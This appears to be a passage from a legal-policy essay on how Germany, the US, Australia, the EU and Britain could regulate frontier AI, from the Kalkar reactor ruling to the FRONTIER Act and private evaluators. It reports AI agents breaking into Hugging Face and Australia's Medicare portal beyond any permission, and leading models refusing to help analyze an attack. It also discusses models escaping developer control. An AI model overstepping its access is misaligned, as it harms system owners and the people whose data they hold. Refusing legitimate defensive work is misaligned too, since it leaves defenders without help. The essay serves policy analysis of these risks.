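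The court held that only parliament could decide whether Germany should use nuclear energy, because the choice deeply affected citizens' freedom, equality and living conditions. Parliament had made that choice by passing the act and did not need a separate law for fast breeders. But if new developments cast doubt on the choice, the constitution might oblige parliament to review it.

*Kalkar* does not clearly require the German parliament to vote on AGI. Building a reactor required the state's permission, but a company can start training a model without it. A citizen would have to argue that allowing AGI by not legislating is also a basic decision, which parliament must make openly. The duty to re-examine a law might be easier to rely on, since the AI accidents of 2026 are the kind of development that can make an old law inadequate.

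The German act required builders to take every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". The court accepted this vague wording because it forced safety measures to keep up with new knowledge. A law that referred only to generally accepted technical rules would lag behind science, and fixed standards could leave people less safe. The court called this approach the "dynamic protection of fundamental rights".

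An AI law with a fixed computing threshold has the weakness the court described. A law modeled on *Kalkar* would instead require the best known methods of testing and containing a model, and let the regulator update the details. But AI researchers do not agree on how to show that a very capable model is safe. Until they do, a regulator that applied the standard strictly would have to refuse every license, and one that applied it leniently could approve almost anything.

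The court also held that a regulator could license a reactor without ruling out an accident with absolute certainty. Citizens must live with the *residual risk* that remains after all the required precautions. But the worse the possible harm, the lower its probability must be. Kersten (2012), in *A Farewell to Residual Risk*, explains that the court applied the same approach in 2010, when it rejected a complaint from a woman who feared that CERN's collider would create black holes. The court said that a disaster of "apocalyptic" size must be completely ruled out by the standards of current knowledge.

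Physicists could explain in detail why the collider would not destroy the earth. An AI developer whose own testers cannot contain a model has no comparable explanation, so a German regulator who took the court's words seriously would have trouble approving the model. A citizen would still have difficulty forcing the regulator to act, because the court said in *Kalkar* that judges should not replace the political branches' assessment of an uncertain future with their own.

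The Kalkar reactor never ran. A Bundestag commission (1982) split over whether to start it. Builders finished it in 1985, but the state government, which opposed nuclear power, withheld the operating license, and the project ended in March 1991, according to *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*.

After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany's parliament set closing dates for all the country's reactors. In 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court held that parliament could respond to Fukushima without any new findings about the danger. But parliament had earlier promised plant owners that they could produce fixed amounts of electricity, and the court found that parliament had violated the property rights of two owners by not letting them produce the remainder. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion. By the same reasoning,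 parliament could respond to an AI accident in another country, but doing so would cost less if it had not already promised developers how long they could operate.

### Money and germs

American biologists began restricting their own research before any law required it. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading scientists asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume in laboratories secure enough for the risk. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health issued rules for the research it funded, and a university that broke them could lose its grants. Congress considered a wider law but did not pass one. Companies mostly followed the rules voluntarily.

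Funding is still the government's main tool. In 2014 it stopped paying for certain experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and in 2017 it allowed funding again, subject to a special review. Such rules raise few constitutional problems because nobody has a right to a grant, but a laboratory with its own money can ignore them. Funding rules would hardly affect frontier AI developers, which raise almost all their money privately.

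Controls on dangerous organisms reach private laboratories too. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a white supremacist, bought plague bacteria by mail, and the next year Congress ordered rules for transferring the most dangerous germs. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, Congress required anyone who held listed germs or toxins, called *select agents*, to register with the government. Laboratories must secure these agents, and the FBI checks the people who handle them. But the FBI concluded that the letters came from Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who worked with anthrax legally.

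Biologists remain mostly free to publish. In 2011 a US advisory board asked two journals to leave out details of how to make bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The board reversed its recommendation a few months later, and both papers appeared. Published knowledge can also weaken controls on materials. Canadian researchers reported in 2018 that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by mail.

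Select-agent law may be a better model for AI weights than nuclear law. Like weights, a germ takes up almost no space, is hard to detect at a border, and can multiply from a single stolen sample. Congress could require any company holding the weights of a listed dangerous model to register, secure the weights, and accept background checks on staff with access to them. These rules would not help once someone had published the weights.

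### How far the nuclear analogy holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It concludes that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it helps to know when a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. These differences matter a great deal to a legislator deciding which policies to copy.

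The U.S. government paid for the atomic bomb and already held most of the materials and secrets in 1946. The Atomic Energy Act of that year mainly moved them from the Army to the Atomic Energy Commission, so it took relatively little from private owners. Private companies developed today's frontier models, and the government would have to buy or seize them to own them. The licensing system of 1954 is therefore a more realistic template for governing AI than the state ownership of 1946.

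*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. It argues that computing power largely determines what a model can do, much as the amount of fissile material affects a bomb's yield. The comparison works well for supply, because a few companies dominate chip manufacturing and, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes, building manufacturing capacity is slow and conspicuous. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the American export controls of October 2022 as the beginning of a non-proliferation system for chips.

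The comparison is weaker for enforcement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that chips are not radioactive, so border guards cannot detect them as they can uranium. A regulator would also have to keep lowering its limits as training methods improved, and each change would subject more ordinary businesses to regulation.

**Copying.** A government that keeps plutonium locked up can prevent a bomb even if the design leaks, but whoever obtains a model's leaked weights has the finished product. Secrecy did not work very well even for the bomb. Hatz recounts that the physicist Leo Szilard tried before the war to persuade colleagues to keep fission research secret, with limited success at best, and that Soviet spies later infiltrated the Manhattan Project. A "born secret" law for AI would also come late, because researchers have already published so much.

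**Civilian value.** In 1946 nuclear energy had few civilian uses, so Congress could require a report and a 90-day wait before each new use. A general AI model has thousands of uses on the day it is released, most of them harmless. Congress could not review them one by one, and a ban would deprive the public of far more than the 1946 monopoly did. Licensing the most capable models would be more practical than licensing each use.

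**Visibility.** Inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but in a data center they would find no physical trace to distinguish a permitted computation from a forbidden one, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025). The paper proposes building controls into the chips and suggests that the government could use the Defense Production Act to make Nvidia prioritize a contract to design them. Until these controls work, *An International Agreement* expects that governments would have to keep monitors on site continuously or shut the chips off.

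## What a country can do about AI built abroad

Governments outside the United States and China mostly depend on AI companies that they cannot inspect without permission. The US government has the same problem with Chinese labs. Nuclear regulation has a similar limit, because a regulator can send inspectors to any reactor in its own country but not to one abroad.

International law gives a state three main grounds for applying its law to someone. *Territory* covers whatever happens inside its borders. *Nationality* covers its own citizens and companies wherever they act, so Congress could regulate an American lab's data center in Norway. The *effects* principle covers conduct abroad that causes harm at home. If a Beijing lab's AI agent hacked a bank in Chicago, American law could apply because the harm occurred there.

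Enforcing a law against people abroad is much harder than passing it. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight people died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch, and the following year the Permanent Court of International Justice found no rule against it. But the court also held that a state may not use its power on another state's territory without permission. Turkey could try the officer because his ship had gone on to Constantinople.

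A country may be unable to collect fines from an AI company that stays outside its borders. Between 2022 and 2024, regulators in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, about €90 million for collecting Europeans' photos. Clearview, which has no office in the European Union, called the Dutch fine "unenforceable". It may be right as long as it keeps its money and executives out of Europe, because American courts do not normally enforce another country's fines.

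### The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America

The United States itself once depended on a foreign company for an important technology. Before the First World War, a subsidiary of the British company Marconi ran most American commercial radio. The US Navy took over the subsidiary's stations in 1917. Two years later, General Electric (GE) was about to sell British Marconi exclusive rights to GE's most powerful transmitter. Franklin Roosevelt, then acting secretary of the Navy, asked GE to talk to the Navy first, and naval officers persuaded GE's managers to keep the transmitter under American control.

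Navy leaders wanted the government to own the stations, but Congress refused. In October 1919 GE instead created the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which bought Marconi's American business. RCA's charter limited foreigners to 20 percent of the voting stock. British Marconi could not easily resist, because the stations at stake were on US soil and it needed GE's transmitter to modernize them.

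Congress put a similar limit into radio law in 1927. Foreigners today may own up to 20 percent of a company that holds a broadcast license, or 25 percent of its parent unless the regulator allows more. Rupert Murdoch became an American citizen in 1985 so he could buy television stations. The policy ended foreign control but also produced a domestic monopoly. RCA gathered so many patents that the Justice Department sued it in 1930.

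Limits on foreign ownership of American radio stations never stopped Americans from listening to foreign shortwave broadcasts, because a transmitter in London needed no American license. A Chinese open-weight model is more like those broadcasts than like a station in New Jersey, although users can also keep a copy of the model.

### *TikTok v. Garland*

Congress used ownership limits again in its 2024 law on TikTok, whose parent company, ByteDance, has operations in China. The law barred anyone in the United States from providing services to "distribute, maintain, or update" the app unless ByteDance gave up control. The law could work without China's help because TikTok needed app stores and hosting companies that American officials could fine.

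In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The Court relied on one danger, that China could use ByteDance to collect Americans' personal data. Because that concern had nothing to do with what anyone said on TikTok, the justices applied only intermediate scrutiny. They accepted Congress's prediction about Chinese spying even though China might not yet have used the data.

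The government also argued that China could secretly change what Americans saw, but the majority did not rely on this argument. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, rejected it, writing that one man's "covert content manipulation" is another's "editorial discretion". The Court stressed that its ruling was narrow and that a law aimed at anyone else would need a separate inquiry.

In January 2026 ByteDance transferred most of TikTok's American business to a new company and kept a stake of just under 20 percent in it, about the share that RCA's charter had allowed foreigners to own.

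### Why a ban works on a company and not on a file

In July 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights. Within days the White House science adviser accused Moonshot of building it by distilling Anthropic's Fable on a large scale, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and "Entity List designations" were possible. Stout (2026) points out in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that the Entity List restricts what Americans may export to a listed company but does not stop them from downloading its model.

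The TikTok ruling would help the government against Moonshot's own app. The app sends users' questions to a company that Beijing can order to hand over data, and the Court accepted almost exactly that danger as a justification in the TikTok case. If a firm in Ohio runs Kimi on its own computers, the data stays in Ohio and that argument no longer applies. The government would then need a different argument, such as that a hidden flaw makes the model write insecure code. A judge might well accept that argument if officials could demonstrate the flaw. A complaint that Kimi repeats Beijing's views on Taiwan would be much closer to the argument that Gorsuch rejected.

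A downloaded model also keeps working without its developer. In 2024 the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans or updating it. The ban affected even the copies people already had, because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates. A similar ban would not disable downloaded copies of Kimi K3, which will work as well in five years as they do today, although newer models will be better by then.

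In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company told the authority that European law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italians could still download the model's weights.

Leaving aside whether model weights are speech, Congress could ban the use of weights from Chinese AI models. Hospitals, banks and federal contractors would obey because they are audited, but a criminal with a copy on a hard drive would not. Congress would also have to define a Chinese model and decide, for example, whether Alibaba's Qwen would still be Chinese after a company in Denver retrained it on its own legal documents. Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* reports that developers have made more than 200,000 derivatives of Qwen models alone, and that Chinese models made up 41 percent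 of downloads on Hugging Face over a year.

A ban would also weaken cyber defense. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, the leading American models refused to analyze the attack because they could not tell a victim from a hacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to examine more than 17,000 recorded events on its own machines (Uren, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, 2026).

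Stout wants the government to concentrate on the American companies whose models others copy. Anthropic says three Chinese labs made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and only Anthropic could have seen the pattern as it happened. Stout's advice is sound on this kind of copying, called distillation, but it does less about labs that would catch up without distillation. Uren notes that experts, including one at OpenAI, doubt that copying explains how good Kimi K3 is.

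China's government may do more than the US government to restrict Chinese open-weight models, since it is reportedly considering limits on their export. Those limits would affect only future releases. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), a letter from more than 200 companies defending open weights, concedes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

### The June order seen from abroad

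Most countries face the opposite problem, that a foreign government might cut off their access to a model. When the Commerce Department used export law against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it made no exception for allies. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) lists Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy among those affected. Anthropic had earlier given 200 institutions in 15 countries a preview of Mythos to test for vulnerabilities, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026).

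Allied governments had no good legal response, so they lobbied. No general rule of international law obliges a country to export, and the EU's 1996 law against obeying certain American sanctions binds European companies, not Anthropic. *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* (Chandler, 2026) reports that Britain and the EU sought exemptions, and that European officials discussed a "trusted partner" scheme with Washington without getting a commitment. The Commerce Department lifted the order after 18 days, and it is unclear whether the lobbying made any difference.

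The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) described the episode as the arrival of the "kill switch", a remote shutdown that Europeans had long feared. It warned that putting American companies' servers in France would give France something to bargain with but would not prevent another shutdown. That is correct for any service the developer still controls, because a company in San Francisco that is ordered to shut off a service can do so wherever its servers are.

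The harm in June was modest, partly because other strong models stayed online. A month earlier, the Australian government had advised its agencies that they did "not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected", as iTnews reported in *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. That advice would be harder to defend if attackers had such a model and defenders did not.

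### Australia and the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and into three other systems. iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent* says the agent opened "public and non-public files". OpenAI found out in August and told the government in mid-September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no sign that the agent had obtained anyone's personal details.

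In April 2026, the Australian Government said that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks (*Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response*, 2026). In November, it announced a new regulator, significant penalties and independent checks of models (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). It plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

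Australia's computer crime laws cover conduct abroad that has a result in Australia, so jurisdiction was not the obstacle to prosecuting OpenAI over the Medicare breach. But the laws generally require that someone intended to get in and knew they had no permission, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the breach. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

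The government is therefore considering a "failure to prevent" offense, under which a company would be guilty if its model did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Australia has had a similar offense for foreign bribery since 2024. Such an offense is well suited to software that has no intentions a court can recognize. It will be hard to decide which steps are reasonable when experts disagree about how to contain a capable agent.

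The planned duties would apply to frontier companies operating in Australia, according to Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*. They would cover OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT there. But the agent could reach a Medicare server whether or not its developer had Australian customers. A lab that did no business in Australia could cause the same breach, and the regulator would have nothing to fine or suspend.

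Officials seem to understand this. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* recommends encouraging frontier companies to do research and training in Australia "to maximise leverage". After the breach, the government was also looking harder at approvals for data centers (The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system*, 2026). These policies could conflict, since slow approvals might discourage companies from building in Australia.

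### The EU AI Act outside Europe

The EU already has the kind of law Australia is planning. Its AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based. Most foreign developers must appoint a representative in the EU. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

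These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and order the developer to restrict or withdraw that model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $67 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, so its maximum fine at that rate would be about $2 billion.

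That is a serious threat to a company with European customers, but a weaker one to a lab that gives its weights away and earns nothing in Europe. The Commission could order such a lab to withdraw its model and could press European hosting sites to remove it, but anyone who had already downloaded it would keep their copy.

The law also mostly exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a model that a developer keeps for internal use, such as the strongest ones at Anthropic and OpenAI, will usually fall outside it. Australia's proposal is broader because it would require security controls at every stage of development, but an Australian inspector would need OpenAI's cooperation to check them in San Francisco.

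Companies can also leave a market or withhold products from it. In 2024 Meta said it would not release in the EU its next models that handled images and sound, because the rules there were too unpredictable.

### A foreign-owned lab in London

Britain has a frontier lab but does not control who owns it. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, when ministers had fewer powers over such deals and did not intervene. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, buyers must now notify the government before taking more than 25 percent of a company in a sensitive field such as AI, and ministers can block the deal or impose conditions. They can also review past deals, but only those completed since November 2020.

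The act also covers some transfers of knowledge. In 2022 ministers stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. Ministers could probably intervene if Google sold DeepMind or licensed its algorithms to an outside buyer, but they could not use the act to change how Google runs DeepMind, which it has owned for twelve years.

The UK Parliament could pass a new law to control DeepMind, since the company's offices and many of its researchers are in London. Parliament would have less control over the model weights, which Google can store in any of its data centers, or over researchers with job offers in California.

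### Computing power at home

Many governments are paying for their own computers to depend less on foreign ones. Chandler reports that in 2026 Britain announced a £500 million Sovereign AI Unit and a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware. The two add up to a little over $2 billion, roughly what Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta plan to invest every day that year. A country the size of Britain will not train a model that matches theirs on that budget.

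A country that cannot train an advanced AI model can still run one, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. A ministry with a modest data center could keep running an open-weight model under any American export order, though the model would be some months behind the leading ones. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the ministry would have to check them for hidden flaws and could not count on Beijing to allow the next release. It would also probably run them on American-designed chips, whose export Washington also controls.

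National programs still rely heavily on American companies. The chief executive of the British cloud company Civo told Chandler that 90 percent of the government's cloud spending goes to the big American providers. He sells a competing service, but the deals Chandler lists also suggest this reliance. Ineffable Intelligence, one of Britain's most promising AI labs, is developing its models on Google's cloud.

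### Whether a dependent country is still sovereign

One view is that a country that depends on foreign AI is sovereign in law but not in practice. Its parliament can pass any AI law it likes, but the law will not matter much if a foreign official can switch off the systems its hospitals and ministries use. The French council cites Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, who lost access to American digital services after the United States sanctioned him. He was doing his job in Europe, but European law did not protect his accounts. The more work a country hands to foreign AI, the more a threat to withdraw that AI can influence decisions unrelated to AI.

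The opposing view is that other countries have leverage because companies need foreign customers. Anthropic said in 2025 that nearly 80 percent of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States. When Italy ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in 2023, the company blocked ChatGPT there, added privacy notices and an age check, and restored service within about a month. No court had ordered OpenAI to apologize to Australian members of parliament, but it sent its strategy chief to do so, according to White, in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

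Each view is partly right. Market access gives a government real influence over how a foreign company treats the country's citizens. It gave Europe no influence over the June order, because the American government forbade Anthropic to keep its European customers, which the company would gladly have done. Market access also gives a government little influence over a model that its developer keeps in-house.

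Through *procurement*, a country can get terms that a regulator cannot. Anthropic showed in its dispute with the Pentagon that it has no way to shut down a Claude model once the military has installed it. A large enough foreign buyer could ask for the same arrangement, with a copy of the weights in its own secure data center. An American order could then end updates and support, but the model would keep running. The buyer would first need the US government's permission to take the weights abroad.

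Few countries could get that permission alone. *Joint bargaining* would give them a better chance, because the allies that lost access in June supply much of what AI needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on German optics. Japanese companies supply many of the chemicals used to make chips. American chipmakers could not replace these supplies quickly. Cutting them off over an 18-day outage would be foolish, but the allied governments could make continued access to AI models part of the next agreement on chip controls, which Washington cannot enforce without them.

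## Whether legislatures can build a lasting AI regulator

When the Commerce Department cut off Fable in June 2026, neither Anthropic nor the allied governments could point to a statute that said when officials may take an AI model offline, because Congress had not written one. Rozenshtein concluded that if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must supply standards and a defined process. Several proposals now try to do that, and they differ most in what happens when the regulator does nothing. Under a licensing law, a developer must wait for an answer, while under most of the other designs it can go ahead until someone stops it.

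### The proposals in Congress

Sam Altman asked a Senate committee in May 2023 for an agency that would license the most capable models. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal outlined a licensing system that September, but Congress did not enact it. In 2025 they introduced a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations to join an Energy Department testing program and give the department whatever it requested, including the model's weights. Releasing a model without taking part would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day.

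The bill requires developers to have their models tested, but a company could still sell a model that did badly. The department would recommend a permanent system to Congress within about a year and could study nationalization as one option. A March 2026 Senate Republican proposal also included an Energy Department evaluation program, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

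In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published two days before the Commerce Department's letter, Dario Amodei compares frontier models to airplanes and argues that developers should have to pass safety tests. Outside testers would check each large model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed unacceptable risk.

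Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) offers several ways to limit that power. One would require an agency to sue for an order instead of issuing one itself. Another would bar the agency from acting on its own view of the danger, so it could step in only if a developer skipped a required report, the outside evaluation was inadequate, or the developer's or evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. This second limit would protect companies from a hostile official, but it would also leave the government with little to act on if the evaluator was too lenient.

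Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. Anthropic's plan exempts small companies, which weakens that accusation. But Anthropic already does much of the testing it wants to require, so the rules would cost some of its large rivals more.

The most detailed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which three House Republicans and three House Democrats introduced in July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It would create an emergency suspension power instead of a licensing requirement. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented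 an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding. Each order would have to give its reasons and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court.

Anthropic got none of this in June. The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could still try to restrict a model under export law by citing a concern about foreign spies, so Congress would need to close that gap for the limit to hold. Defying an order would carry a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day, but Anthropic earns that much in about 80 minutes. The bill's criminal penalties for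 willful violations would probably deter executives more.

Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating a third approach. Their draft would create a *duty of care* requiring companies to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks (Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). The government could block some releases, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests and had published no text by mid-September (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

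Congress has passed none of these proposals as of early December 2026. The Senate talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed that bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee that month. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3. A licensing bill could also face a veto, because President Trump's June order expressly rejected mandatory licensing (Akin Gump, *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, 2026).

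### Whether the president could fire the regulators

Congress could create a five-member commission to license frontier models and let the president fire its members only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". It gave members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) this protection in 1914 and members of the Atomic Energy Commission the same protection in 1946. But in March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these grounds. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

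Six justices sided with Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), which overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 Supreme Court precedent that had protected FTC members from removal without cause. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the president must be able to remove anyone who uses executive power on the president's behalf. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that an agency uses executive power when it makes binding rules for private parties, decides cases against them or sues them for the government. An AI licensing commission would do at least the first two, so a court would almost certainly strike down the same protection for its members.

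The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve. Five justices upheld job protection for its governors because the Founders had wanted to keep politics out of monetary policy, according to Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026). The Federal Reserve can trace its role to a national bank founded in 1791. An AI commission has no comparable history, even though presidents may be as tempted to favor one AI company as to demand low interest rates.

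Congress could still make a commission harder for a president to control. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum, or a supermajority that includes a member of the minority party. A president can defeat either rule by firing commissioners. When Trump removed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board lost its quorum and could not decide cases for most of the year. A licensing commission that lost its quorum could not issue new licenses to developers, whereas one that only had the power to stop dangerous models would be unable to stop them.

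A better design might separate testing from licensing. The *Slaughter* majority noted that not every office Congress creates carries executive power. Congress could therefore try to limit the president's power to fire the heads of an institute that tests models and publishes the results, and leave licensing decisions to an official the president can fire at will. A president who wanted to approve a dangerous model would then have to overrule the institute in public. No court has approved this arrangement for AI, and the government could argue that compulsory testing is itself an exercise of executive power.

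The FRONTIER Act would not create an independent regulator. An under secretary appointed by the commerce secretary would write its rules, so the Senate would not vote on the appointment. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, points out that a single line in the definitions creates the position. The bill's enforcement is more durable, because state attorneys general, whom the president can't fire, could sue for most of its civil penalties.

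### How specific the law must be

The nondelegation doctrine is a much smaller obstacle. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to uphold a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service for rural areas, schools and poor households. Opponents had objected that Congress let the Federal Communications Commission decide how much money to collect. Justice Kagan wrote that Congress must make clear what policy an agency should pursue and where its power ends. The statute told the commission to collect what was "sufficient" for the services it described, and the majority thought this limited the commission enough without a dollar cap.

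The FRONTIER Act's definition of danger would easily meet that standard. It defines a catastrophic risk as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed kind, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The bill's safety requirement is vaguer. A developer must reduce the risk enough that the model's "anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk". Courts would probably accept that too, since in 2001 the Supreme Court upheld a law that told regulators to set air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health". The wording is more worrying as policy than as law, because a model expected to bring enormous economic growth could pass despite a real chance of killing thousands of people.

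*Slaughter* may even help a broad mandate survive. Justice Kavanaugh joined the majority in *Consumers' Research* but wrote separately that giving power to agencies outside the president's control raised its own constitutional problem. An AI commission whose members the president could fire would not have that problem.

### Changing the threshold in time

A regulator also has to keep up with training methods. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and gives the under secretary 180 days to complete three sets of rules. The under secretary could later raise the computing threshold, but the sponsors' summary mentions no power to lower it. The power to lower it matters more, because better training methods call for a lower threshold. Without that power, the regulator could exempt companies but not add them. Anthropic's framework sets its starting threshold at 10^25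 operations and suggests that a test of a model's capabilities may eventually need to replace it.

The financial thresholds differ in a similar way. The FRONTIER Act requires annual audits only for developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, so a lab with billions from investors and no product would be exempt. Anthropic's proposal would cover developers with either $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending, which would include that lab.

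Drug law has a faster way to change the rules. Chemists used to get around bans by slightly altering an illegal drug. In 1984, Congress responded by letting the attorney general temporarily ban a new substance on 30 days' notice, to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety, while officials worked on a permanent rule. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld this power in *Touby v. United States* (1991). Congress could let an AI regulator lower its threshold for a year or two in the same way, while the regulator went through notice and comment.

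Speed will not help if nobody knows how to do the tests. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's plan for a federal law lists duties that must be carried out in sequence and that depend on prerequisites it does not state. The same is true of the FRONTIER Act. The largest developers would have to hire licensed evaluators, but the under secretary must first write the licensing rules and then find organizations that qualify.

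### Private evaluators and public power

Most of these plans rely on private evaluators, because the government has too few experts. The Constitution limits the power Congress can give them. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry set hours and wages for the rest. But in *Consumers' Research* the justices accepted a private company's role in calculating phone companies' payments, because the commission supervised the company and made the final decisions.

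Evaluators under the FRONTIER Act would probably be within that line. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary would decide what to do. A law that banned the release of any model without a private certificate would be legally riskier, especially if the developer could not appeal to a public official. Federal appeals courts disagreed about whether a private authority could enforce national horse racing rules, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told them to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*.

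The evaluators' lack of independence may be a bigger problem than their constitutional status. Under the FRONTIER Act, each developer would choose its own evaluator. Anthropic warns that companies will pick the most generous one, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Amodei's comparison with aviation supports the warning. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes of the plane in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

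### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have already given outside evaluators access voluntarily. Six METR evaluators have employee-like access at Anthropic, which compares them to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions to their reports. Its other evaluators have less access and fewer rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

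Anthropic has given one group broad access, while OpenAI has divided the work among four. Four groups may notice more kinds of problems, but a group with a fixed scope may be unable to follow a problem outside that scope. OpenAI's right to ask for a delay could matter more than redactions if a release is only days away. An assessor can refuse such a request, but might find that difficult if it hopes to keep its access.

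The president can't fire these assessors, which is an advantage over federal inspectors, but they are still a poor substitute for a regulator. A bank can't legally turn federal examiners away, and obstructing them is a crime, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic because the company agreed to have them. If they concluded that an unreleased model was too dangerous to keep running, they could publish a warning but could not order Anthropic to turn it off. The FRONTIER Act would give evaluators at the largest developers a legal right to see unredacted records at any time and to report directly to an official who could act.

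### State laws and federal override

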